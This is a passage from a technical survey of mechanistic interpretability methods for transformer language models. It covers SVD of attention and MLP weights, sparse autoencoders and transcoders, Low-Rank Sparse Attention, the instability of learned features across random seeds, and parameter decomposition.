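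The two directions coincide if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Franco and colleagues tested how much unevenness matters by varying it over the range they estimated for GPT-2. In a small model with frozen features, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even near the top of that range. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions but far from exact.

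### Singular vectors inside attention heads

Franco and colleagues also trained small models in which both the features and the QK matrix could change. In one, 100 features shared 50 dimensions and the head had to recognise 20 pairs of them. All 20 pairs ended up aligned with singular vectors, and the features became closer to orthogonal. The researchers think the attention loss aligns the singular vectors with the features, while the penalty for confusing features makes the features orthogonal.

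The 20 pairs had steadily decreasing target scores, which helps SVD separate them. If several orthogonal pairs were equally important, the ideal QK matrix would have equal singular values, so SVD could return any rotation of them.

In a real model the features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. The score between positions i and j is

s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j).

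If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should dominate this sum. The researchers tested this on heads already known to take part in indirect object identification, the name-completion task. Since only differences between scores affect the softmax, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens to get a relative score. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four terms were typically enough to reach this relative score, and the sums became sparser during training. GPT-2 gave broadly similar results over 128 prompts. The largest terms often had some of the smallest singular values.

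Two features of the test make it less decisive. First, it counts the fewest terms whose sum reaches the relative score, so it can miss terms that cancel each other. If the contributions are 5, 4, −4 and −4, the total is 1, and the test counts only one term because the first alone exceeds the total. Second, the control experiment randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, which produces a different matrix. The sparsity disappeared, so the trained matrix fits the tokens unusually well. This doesn't show that SVD describes the matrix better than another rank-one sum of the same matrix would.

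In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) asked how many singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a task. They gave every direction of every head and MLP matrix an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions with as few directions as possible. For OV and MLP matrices, they replaced a rejected direction's input with input from a slightly altered prompt that had a different answer, so the direction could no longer carry information about the correct answer.

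| Task | Directions rejected | Accuracy, reduced / full | Divergence from full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 91.3% | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Naming a later year | 95.2% | not given | 0.23 | 0.33 |

The pronoun result is good, but accuracy on the first task falls by nine points. Exact match for years may be low partly because many years can complete a phrase such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13". The trained selection reproduced the model's predictions better than choosing the directions with the largest singular values, which again suggests that those values are a poor guide to importance.

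In one head known for copying names, the first singular direction of the QK matrix responded to the opening token of the text, another gave positive scores to people's names and negative scores to verbs such as "went", and a third responded to names in general. This supports the idea that one head can combine several functions.

The pronoun task also shows that a direction's top tokens can be misleading. One direction in the last layer had a singular value of 22.07, and its top tokens were "herself", "Her" and "her". But its average activation was 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women, so it contributed almost nothing to the choice of pronoun, and the trained weights excluded it. They kept a direction in the previous layer with a singular value of only 9.15, whose average activation was −0.273 on prompts about men and 0.652 on prompts about women.

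Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the activations of the gender directions with their averages for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5 per cent of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7 per cent of "she" predictions to "he". When they also doubled the strength of the change, the figures rose to 100 and 67 per cent. They describe the flips as perfect, but the change from "she" to "he" became perfect only when they amplified it further. They added the change directly to the final residual stream, so the experiment tests only the directions' immediate effect on the output, not any effect through later layers.

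The paper appends a constant 1 to each stream vector so that one matrix can include the biases, which creates a further problem. The key bias has no effect on GPT-2's attention weights, but it changes the singular vectors of this enlarged matrix. Two models with identical attention weights could therefore have different singular vectors. Leaving out the key bias would remove this ambiguity.

### Small singular values

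A term contributes σ_k u_k (v_k · x), so its size depends on both σ_k and the input x. Ranking terms by singular value alone assumes that inputs have equally large components along every reading direction v_k.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares trained matrices with random ones. The singular values of a large random matrix fall in a predictable range. For a 3,072 × 768 matrix, the shape of W_in in GPT-2 small, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times a typical scale, while for a square matrix it starts at zero. A very small singular value would therefore be unusual in a random rectangular matrix, and in a trained one it may mean that the layer learned to suppress a direction.

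In BERT, Pythia and Llama, singular vectors whose singular values fell outside the range expected of a random matrix tended to align with the directions in which the layer's inputs varied most. In some MLP matrices, this was true of the vectors with the smallest singular values as well as those with the largest. The researchers also removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all Pythia matrices of one type. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths.

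Staats and colleagues found that small singular values became more important when they fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth from its matrices before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards sharply reduced it. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether removing small singular values is harmless, since some removed them after fine-tuning and others did not fine-tune at all.

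The findings for the MLP matrices of BERT and Pythia are the most useful for interpretation, because those neurons have no adjustable scale. The attention findings are harder to interpret. Staats and colleagues report that W_O stays close to random while W_Q and W_V do not, but this contrast concerns how training happened to divide each product between its factors, and that division doesn't affect what the head computes.

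### Singular vectors and the MLP's activation function

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026), Xue and Andrzejak apply SVD to the MLP weights of the GPT-2 family. They treat each singular vector pair as a unit, with a "detector" that responds to an input pattern and an "effector" that determines what the unit writes, and they measure how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. They report that this finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a replacement for the MLP, and without the replacement's approximation errors.

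The decomposition is exact for W_out alone, because the layer only adds a bias after this matrix. The reading directions of W_out are patterns of neuron activations. But explaining what produces those patterns requires going back through the activation function, which doesn't act on the singular directions of W_in separately. Suppose one direction contributes (1, 1) to the inputs of two ReLU neurons and another contributes (1, −1). Their sum is (2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU to each contribution before adding gives (2, 1). The effect of one direction therefore depends on which others are active, a problem that individual neurons do not have.

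In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) propose taking the SVD of blocks of neighbouring columns instead of the whole matrix. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they measured the share of a layer's output that lay along each direction. In the MLP output matrix of layer 12, the average share exceeded that of a random direction by 0.122 for the blocks and 0.015 for the whole matrix.

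The comparison is biased against ordinary SVD. At the default settings, the MLP matrix gives 36 directions. Ordinary singular directions are orthogonal, so their shares of the output add up to at most 1 and average at most 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so their average can count the same part of the output more than once. An average of 0.122 is possible only with heavy overlap. The 36 ordinary singular directions average 0.015, so together they account for more than half the output. The blocks also depend on the arbitrary order of the neurons.

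One kind of MLP avoids the activation function altogether. In a bilinear MLP, each neuron multiplies two linear readings of the stream, (a_i · x)(b_i · x), and writes the product along a direction c_i. To study the layer's effect on a chosen output direction d, one can combine all the neurons into a single matrix:

d · MLP(x) = x^T B x,  with B = Σ_i (d · c_i) a_i b_i^T.

Replacing B by the average of B and its transpose doesn't change the result, and makes the matrix symmetric. It then has orthogonal eigenvectors e_k with real eigenvalues λ_k, and the effect becomes

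λ_1 (e_1 · x)² + λ_2 (e_2 · x)² + …

For a single neuron that computes x_1 x_2, for instance, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2. The formula gives (x_1 + x_2)²/4 − (x_1 − x_2)²/4, which equals x_1 x_2.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained models with bilinear layers in 2024 and found that a few eigenvectors often captured most of what mattered for an output, in both image classifiers and small language models. They used the eigenvectors to construct images that fooled a classifier, to detect overfitting, and to find small circuits in a language model from its weights. This improves on applying SVD to W_in and W_out separately, because the eigenvectors describe the whole layer. But the method requires bilinear layers, and the SwiGLU layers common in current models still contain a nonlinear function. Each output direction also has its own eigenvectors.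 One could decompose the layer for all outputs at once, using a three-way array of numbers, but different rules then determine whether the decomposition is unique.

### More features than singular vectors

Superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, conflicts with SVD. The singular vectors have to be orthogonal, and there can't be more of them than the rank of the matrix, which is at most 64 for an attention head in GPT-2.

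The orthogonality condition causes problems even with two features. Suppose a head reads "cat" and "dog" along directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and writes two orthogonal outputs with equal strength. SVD returns directions along the sum and difference of the reading directions, with singular values of about 1.22 and 0.71, because the original directions aren't orthogonal. An analyst would find one direction for "cat or dog" and another for "cat rather than dog", and neither would correspond to one of the head's original mappings. The opposing "fire" and "ice" tokens that Millidge and Black found could have arisen in a similar way, though we can't tell from the token lists alone.

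Because of the rank limit, SVD can miss features completely. For example, suppose a matrix reads and writes each of three directions in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, with strength 1. The three rank-one terms add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix. SVD returns two directions, both with singular value 1.5, and these can be any orthogonal pair in the plane. No method could recover the three directions from this matrix alone, since many other sets of features have the same sum. Recovering them requires information about which inputs occur.

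*Sparse Attention Decomposition* suggests that a head could partly get round the rank limit by representing a feature as a combination of several singular vectors, since 64 directions have far more than 64 combinations. Each singular vector would then be part of several features and would no longer have a single meaning. When Franco and colleagues gave their small model more feature pairs than its head had dimensions, most singular vectors still aligned with features, while the less important features tended to share one. If real heads behave like this, SVD would separate their most important functions but mix the others together. Learning the parts from the model's behaviour avoids both limits, because the parts need not be orthogonal and there can be more of them than the matrix's rank.

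## The case for learned sparse replacements

The three directions 120 degrees apart can't be recovered from their matrix, but they can sometimes be recovered from the inputs. If each input contains only one of the three features, in varying amounts, the inputs lie on three rays from the origin, and a plot shows the directions. If every input contained all three in random amounts, the points would form a cloud. So researchers can recover more directions than there are dimensions, provided few are active at once.

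If a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, no basis, including neurons or singular vectors, can give each feature its own axis. Researchers who take this view learn a larger set of directions, called a dictionary, from the model's activations on real text, and accept that the resulting sparse replacement only approximates the model.

### Dictionaries for vectors and for layers

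A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ_a f_a(x) d_a,

where b is a constant, the d_a are the learned directions and the activations f_a(x) are mostly zero. Each activation comes from a linear reading of x followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training minimises the squared error while limiting how many features are active, either through a penalty on the activations or by keeping only the k largest (a TopK SAE).

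A transcoder has the same form, but it reads an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output. Its sum resembles the exact sum over neurons, but it has more terms, fewer of them are active on any input, and it leaves an error.

An SAE provides directions that an analyst can use to interpret the model's weights, much as Elhage and colleagues used token embeddings to turn W_QK into a table of token pairs. It does not divide the weights themselves.

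### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this to attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Replacing both vectors in a head's score by their SAE expansions gives

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(x_i) f_b(x_j) d_a^T W_QK d_b + terms with constants or errors.

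The number d_a^T W_QK d_b depends only on the weights and the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats these numbers as a table of potentials, which the activations scale on a given text. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 268 million pairs, but if 64 features are active at each position, only 4,096 pairs contribute to a given attention score.

The expansion is exact if it includes the error terms, apart from the usual linear treatment of normalisation. For rotary models, W_QK must also depend on the distance between the query and key positions.

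As with GPT-2's biases, a constant on the key side has no effect after the softmax (leaving normalisation aside), but a constant on the query side raises the head's attention scores for certain sources whatever the destination token. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, and separates these effects by splitting each vector into its mean and the remainder. The pairwise interactions between features were quite sparse, and in one example text one pair interacted much more strongly than any other.

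Kamath and colleagues used the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that copied the name seemed to combine extra attention to names in general with extra attention to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the key-side features for an aunt's or uncle's name, only inside the attention scores of the chosen heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

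When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", two kinds of interaction stood out. A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms were weak, so the table of interactions has rank at least two. The approach promises results like this one, which divides one head's score into parts with separate meanings without requiring those parts to be orthogonal.

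When the model was asked whether a banana was a given colour, one group of heads attended to "banana" from the matching colour, "yellow", and another group attended to it from a mismatched colour, "red". Replacing the yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the stated colour, as they had expected. The eigenvalues of W_QK also tended to be positive for the first group and negative for the second. This check doesn't use the dictionary, so it makes the finding more convincing than the feature labels alone would.

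To decide which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues needed the other half of the head as well. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t in the next layer is

f_s f_t Σ_h A^h d_t^T W_OV^h d_s,

where A^h is head h's attention from the target's position to the source's. With dictionaries only on the MLP layers, features many layers apart would be connected by an exponential number of paths through heads. Placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer limits each path between neighbouring dictionaries to one head. The price is that the connections through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

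These are case studies on chosen prompts. The expansion also explains the attention scores rather than the attention weights, which depend on the scores at other positions too. Kamath and colleagues could inspect those positions by hand but had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. In a multiple-choice example, they couldn't trace how the model identified the correct answer because SAE errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

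### Choosing the simplest division into heads

Expanding a head's score keeps the computation divided by the original heads, so if a function is spread over several heads, each expansion shows only part of it. Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to replace the heads themselves with the wide "attention replacement layer" described earlier. Matching the original outputs doesn't determine how the new heads divide the computation, since a replacement with enough large heads could copy the old ones and leave the rest unused, so another criterion is needed to choose between the solutions.

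Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, proposed a penalty for each replacement head of the form

[N(W_QK) N(W_OV)]^β, with β between 1/2 and 1.

Here N is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Minimising it favours low rank. For example, singular values of 1 and 0 have the same sum of squares as two values of about 0.71, but they add up to 1 instead of about 1.41.

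To see where the limits on β come from, suppose a head's QK and OV matrices each have two directions of strength 1. Both nuclear norms are 2, so the penalty is 4^β, or about 2.83 for β = 3/4.

- If the head contains two unrelated skip-trigrams, each needs one QK direction and one OV direction. Two separate rank-one heads cost 1 each, a total of 2, so splitting is cheaper. This holds whenever β is above 1/2.
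- If the head performs induction, either way of matching the context can go with either kind of information to be moved. Splitting it into rank-one heads takes four of them, at a total cost of 4, so keeping one head is cheaper. This holds whenever β is below 1.

The example leaves out the softmax, but it shows that the penalty separates unrelated functions and keeps together those that share parts, rather than simply pushing every head towards rank one.

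Computing singular values at every training step is expensive. Fortunately, penalising the squared entries of the factors has the same effect. For any factors with W_Q^T W_K = M,

½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) ≥ N(M),

and balanced factors reach equality. With single numbers, a product of 4 costs 4 when the factors are 2 and 2, but 8.5 when they are 1 and 4. For matrices, the even split of M = U S V^T into √S U^T and √S V^T, described earlier, gives each factor a squared size of N(M), so their average is N(M) too. No other factors can do better, because N(M) is the inner product of W_Q U and W_K V, which cannot exceed ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ and so cannot exceed the average of the two squares.

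Transforming the factors by A and A^-T does not change their product M, so training can lower the penalty along this symmetry until the factors are balanced. The remaining penalty depends only on M. The same symmetry makes a query's coordinates meaningless, but here it is harmless and even useful.

The penalty still relies on a convention, since singular values depend on how we measure length in the residual stream. In their experiments, Jermyn and colleagues found replacement heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They suspected poor optimisation was the cause, and they had no clear measure for comparing different versions. They ask readers to treat the whole update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

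Their simpler experiments gave firmer evidence that functions are spread across heads. A multitoken transcoder has features that read at one position and write at another, and each feature moves information using its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. The researchers trained these with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked less coherent. This supports dividing attention into units other than the architecture's heads, although the method takes the original attention patterns as given and so can't explain them.

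### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

The most developed replacement for attention layers is Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Each Lorsa head has a rank-one OV matrix, so its value at each position is a single number and it writes in a single direction. At position i, head h computes

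z_i^h = Σ_j A_ij^h (w_h · x_j)

and would add z_i^h o_h to the output, where w_h is its reading direction and o_h its writing direction. Only the K heads with the largest z at that position actually contribute.

The attention weights still come from ordinary queries and keys, but groups of heads share them. For Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, a Lorsa layer has about 6,000 heads in 96 groups of 64, with 64 heads active per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, it has about 32,000 heads in 256 groups, with 128 active. Both replacements have eight times as many parameters as the original attention layers. He and colleagues trained them on 800 million tokens to predict each original layer's output from the same input. Squared error was the only objective, and the sparsity comes from the limit on active heads.

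In tests on Pythia, the new heads left 11.3 per cent of the variance in the output unexplained when training started from random query and key weights, and 11.2 per cent when it started from the original ones. Keeping the original weights fixed left 12.4 per cent unexplained, so training found attention patterns that worked somewhat better for the new heads. The two starting points gave nearly equal results, but the runs may have learned different heads.

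To compare interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o describe a head from its strongest activations or attention patterns, then predict how it would behave on other text. In 24 comparisons with SAEs of the same size trained on attention outputs, Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three, and no differently in fifteen. This result is respectable because a Lorsa head also shows which earlier tokens its output came from.

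For example, for "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads move information about the first number, and each follows a simple rule. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and a third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so the heads together identify the number.

He and colleagues also traced Pythia's Lorsa heads back to the original heads. For about half of them, a single original head supplied at least 90 per cent of the output. Another quarter needed two original heads, and the rest needed three or more. The paper's main text says that only about 25 per cent of the Lorsa heads spread across several original heads, but the breakdown in its appendix implies about half.

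Reading and writing therefore divide fairly well into rank-one pieces, but attention scores do not. Lorsa's error rose sharply when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than the original heads'. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble rebuilding attention patterns from pairs of rank-one query and key features. Around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't reduce the error. An induction head has to match many different previous tokens, so a multidimensional score may be the right unit for it.

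Lorsa has other weaknesses. Most of its heads were inactive, and early attempts to find Lorsa heads that compose through queries or keys failed. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) proposes initializing Lorsa heads in the subspace that each original head actively uses. Researchers have also applied Lorsa to other models, including the chess transformer in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). In that model, every transcoder and Lorsa layer explained more than 60 per cent of the variance, with lower values for Lorsa in the middle layers. A layer near 60 per cent could miss much of what the original layer computes.

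### Different seeds give different features

Learned dictionaries were meant to avoid an arbitrary choice of basis. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the two runs differed only in their random starting weights.

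The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs the features to maximise their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared reading directions or writing directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42 per cent of features were shared, and only 30 per cent were for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

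The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but some had precise descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss features that a person would find meaningful. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it.

### Larger dictionaries change the units

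Researchers are also free to choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives "canonical" features, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 small, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

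Some of the added features reduced the error because they captured information missing from the smaller dictionary. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 had no similar feature. Other added features increased the error because they duplicated information already present. Some of these were more specific versions of an existing feature, an effect called feature splitting. In an earlier study, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

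Other features in the larger dictionaries combined several features from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with an invented example of three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine features, one for each combination, need only one active. The sparsity objective therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", even if the model treats colour and shape independently.

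This directly affects explanations of attention. Suppose a query feature adds 3 to a head's score for "blue" and 1 for "square". With the small dictionary, an analyst finds two terms, 3 and 1, and concludes that the head attends mainly to blue things. With the large one, the analyst finds a single term of 4 for "blue square", even though the score and the weights are the same.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions of an existing one to show that features in a large dictionary can be divided further. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to represent each direction. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for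 guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the researchers had to choose its size too, so there is no more reason to consider its parts final. They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

### Whether better training can fix this

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that inconsistency is not inevitable. They start from a uniqueness theorem about two sparse dictionaries that both reproduce the data exactly with k active features. If no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same vector, and the data cover enough combinations, the two dictionaries must be the same apart from the order and scaling of their features. This result is much stronger than any available for an arbitrary sum of rank-one matrices, and it explains why the three rays in the opening example determine their directions.

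The theorem's conditions are demanding, though. Its guarantee assumes a number of examples equal to k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. For 16,384 features with 64 active, that is more than 10^360 examples. Fewer may be enough in practice. For a dictionary of 16 features, the formula gave 940,800 examples, but Song and colleagues used only 50,000 and their TopK SAEs still reached a consistency of about 0.97. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

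On activations from real language models, Song and colleagues reached a consistency of 0.80 with TopK SAEs. This figure is the average similarity of paired features, not the share of features that match. If 60 per cent of features matched perfectly and the other 40 per cent had a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80. So the result doesn't contradict the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. The two papers do differ on TopK SAEs, which were the more consistent type in Song and colleagues' synthetic experiment but less consistent than the standard type when Paulo and Belrose tested real models.

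In the largest study of seed dependence so far, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency.

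As a group, though, the unstable features occupied a similar subspace in each run. The researchers reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Training recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature learned for the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, because the SAE picked a different set of directions within the plane. This is much like the freedom to rotate singular vectors with equal singular values, except that it affects only part of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this effect accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

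More training data helped only up to a point, with about 8 per cent of features still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made more difference. TopK SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each feature, both explained 90.2 per cent of the variance, but 11.8 per cent of features were unstable in the TopK version and 3.8 per cent in the JumpReLU version. Standard SAEs had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. Pooling features from several runs, keeping the most reproducible ones and training briefly again gave a more stable dictionary with nearly the same accuracy.

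Stability across runs is useful evidence because it is easy to find readable descriptions for features. On a GPT-2 with random weights, SAE features still received high interpretability scores, but very few of them reappeared across runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that SAEs can perform well without having reproducible features. Even a stable feature may be a product of the sparsity objective, since that objective could lead every run to learn "blue square".

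An analyst can reduce the problem for attention scores by summing all the terms that involve an unstable group. If two dictionaries divide the same subspace differently, their individual terms will differ, but the total for that subspace should be about the same. An analyst can also avoid dictionaries of activations. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for features in queries and keys without a prior dictionary or training, while *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) expands W_QK over pairs of pieces learned from the weights.

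## The case for learned parts of the weights

Transcoders and Lorsa replace the model's layers with wider ones of a different form, and even an accurate replacement may compute its outputs differently from the original. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and colleagues propose dividing the weights themselves, which they call parameter decomposition. They look for parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. The sum of any selection of parts is a set of weights that the original architecture can run, with the same softmax and activation functions.

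The approach only works if a model doesn't use all its weights at once, and there is some reason to think it doesn't. If part of a matrix reads a direction that the current input doesn't contain, that part outputs zero, and removing it changes nothing on that input. The output weights of a ReLU neuron that is off also have no effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* assumes this kind of modularity, since a network that used all its mechanisms equally on every input would have no separable parts to find.

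### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Each part was a complete set of weights for the model. The method estimated how much each part contributed to the output, kept the top-ranked ones for each batch of inputs, and trained the parts so that those alone could reproduce the model's output. It worked on toy models, but every part took as much memory as the whole model, so a thousand parts of a model with 67 million weights would need 67 billion numbers.

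Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called parameter subcomponents. A rank-one piece of a 768 × 768 matrix can be stored as 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. The method also replaces the earlier method's fixed number of parts per batch with a separate network trained to predict which subcomponents an input needs. It checks these predictions by scaling down the rest by random amounts.

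Random checks were too weak for language models. A deliberate search could find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal made the decomposed model perform worse than random guessing. Adversarial parameter decomposition, the 2026 version, makes this search part of training and adds a penalty that separates unrelated functions sharing one piece. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes this version as the first to decompose a whole transformer language model.

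Some methods for dividing the weights into parts don't require the parts to add up to the original weights. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, describe one such method, local loss landscape decomposition, which searches for directions in weight space that can reconstruct the gradients for each input.

### How the 2026 method divides a matrix

For each weight matrix W, the method learns

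W = u_1 v_1^T + … + u_C v_C^T + Δ.

As in SVD, each term reads one direction v_c and writes one direction u_c, but the directions don't have to be orthogonal and there can be more terms than the rank of W. The remainder Δ is W minus the sum of these terms, so the terms and Δ add up to exactly W throughout training.

The network that predicts which pieces are needed is called the causal importance function. It takes the model's activations as input and gives each piece, at each position in the text, a number g_c between 0 and 1. A piece with g_c = 1 has to stay, while one with g_c = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's final output. The remainder always has importance 0.

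In the main experiment, this function is an eight-layer transformer that reads the inputs to all 24 of the model's decomposed matrices. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. It doesn't contribute directly to the output, but it determines when each piece matters, and nobody has interpreted how it does so.

To test the importances, the method multiplies each piece by a mask

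m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

where r_c is between 0 and 1. If g_c is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r_c is. If g_c is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The method then runs the model with the masked matrices and measures the KL divergence from the original output, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. It does this with random values of r_c, and again with values that gradient ascent has adjusted to make the divergence as large as possible.

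Training minimises five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Property it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed outputs under the most harmful masks found | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed outputs under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance minimality | The total of g_c^p over pieces and positions | Few pieces needed on any input |
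| Frequency minimality | Pieces needed at many positions | Simple pieces |
| Remainder size | The squared entries of Δ | Pieces that sum to the original weights |

Mechanistic faithfulness means that a decomposition reflects how the model computes its output and does not merely reproduce that output.

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty when p = 2, but about 0.16 when p = 0.4. As p falls, the penalty therefore gets closer to counting the pieces with nonzero importance. Starting with a higher p makes the early stages of training easier to optimise.

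The frequency loss is included because a rank-one piece isn't necessarily simple. Two unrelated mechanisms that write the same direction can merge into a single rank-one piece, since u v_1^T + u v_2^T = u (v_1 + v_2)^T. If the mechanisms are never needed together, the total importance penalty is the same whether they are merged or split. The frequency loss adds a penalty of roughly s log_2(1 + s) for a piece needed at s positions. A merged piece needed at 8 positions adds about 25.4, while two separate pieces needed at 4 positions each add about 18.6 in total. The researchers justify the logarithm partly by description length, but they say they chose it largely because it worked, and they aren't confident that any of the five losses is the best choice.

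### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

Removing all the unneeded parts at once and checking that the output stays the same is not a sufficient test of a decomposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a counterexample that passes this test but is just a lookup table. For every training input, it has a part that produces the right output on that input and is marked as needed only there. One more part makes the sum of all the parts equal the original weights.

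Suppose a model has a single weight, computes 3x, and has three training inputs. The lookup table has three parts, each equal to 3, and a fourth equal to −6, so the total is 3. On each input, the one part marked as needed correctly gives 3x. If the three inputs' parts are really separate, leaving a second one on should not change the output, but it changes it to 6x. Leaving the fourth on instead gives −3x. The decomposition passes when all the unneeded parts are off but fails for almost every other combination.

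If the parts are separate, those an input doesn't use can be on, off or partly on in any combination without changing the output. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix can be divided into one part that reads and writes the first coordinate and another that does the same for the second. On the input (1, 0), the second part outputs zero, so turning it fully or partly off makes no difference.

The stricter test also counts two parts as needed if they cancel on some input, because removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not. As a result, a set of parts that explains one input can be combined with a set that explains another, and the combined set should work on both inputs.

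The researchers give an example of what the weaker test misses. After "< u , v", their model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that predicts ">" with everything else off and found one with just 14, but it failed completely under adversarial masks. From the larger set that survived such masks, they removed the output pieces of the second attention layer. With all the unneeded pieces off, the probability of ">" stayed at almost 1, which made the layer look irrelevant. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 that the original model gives without the same pieces.

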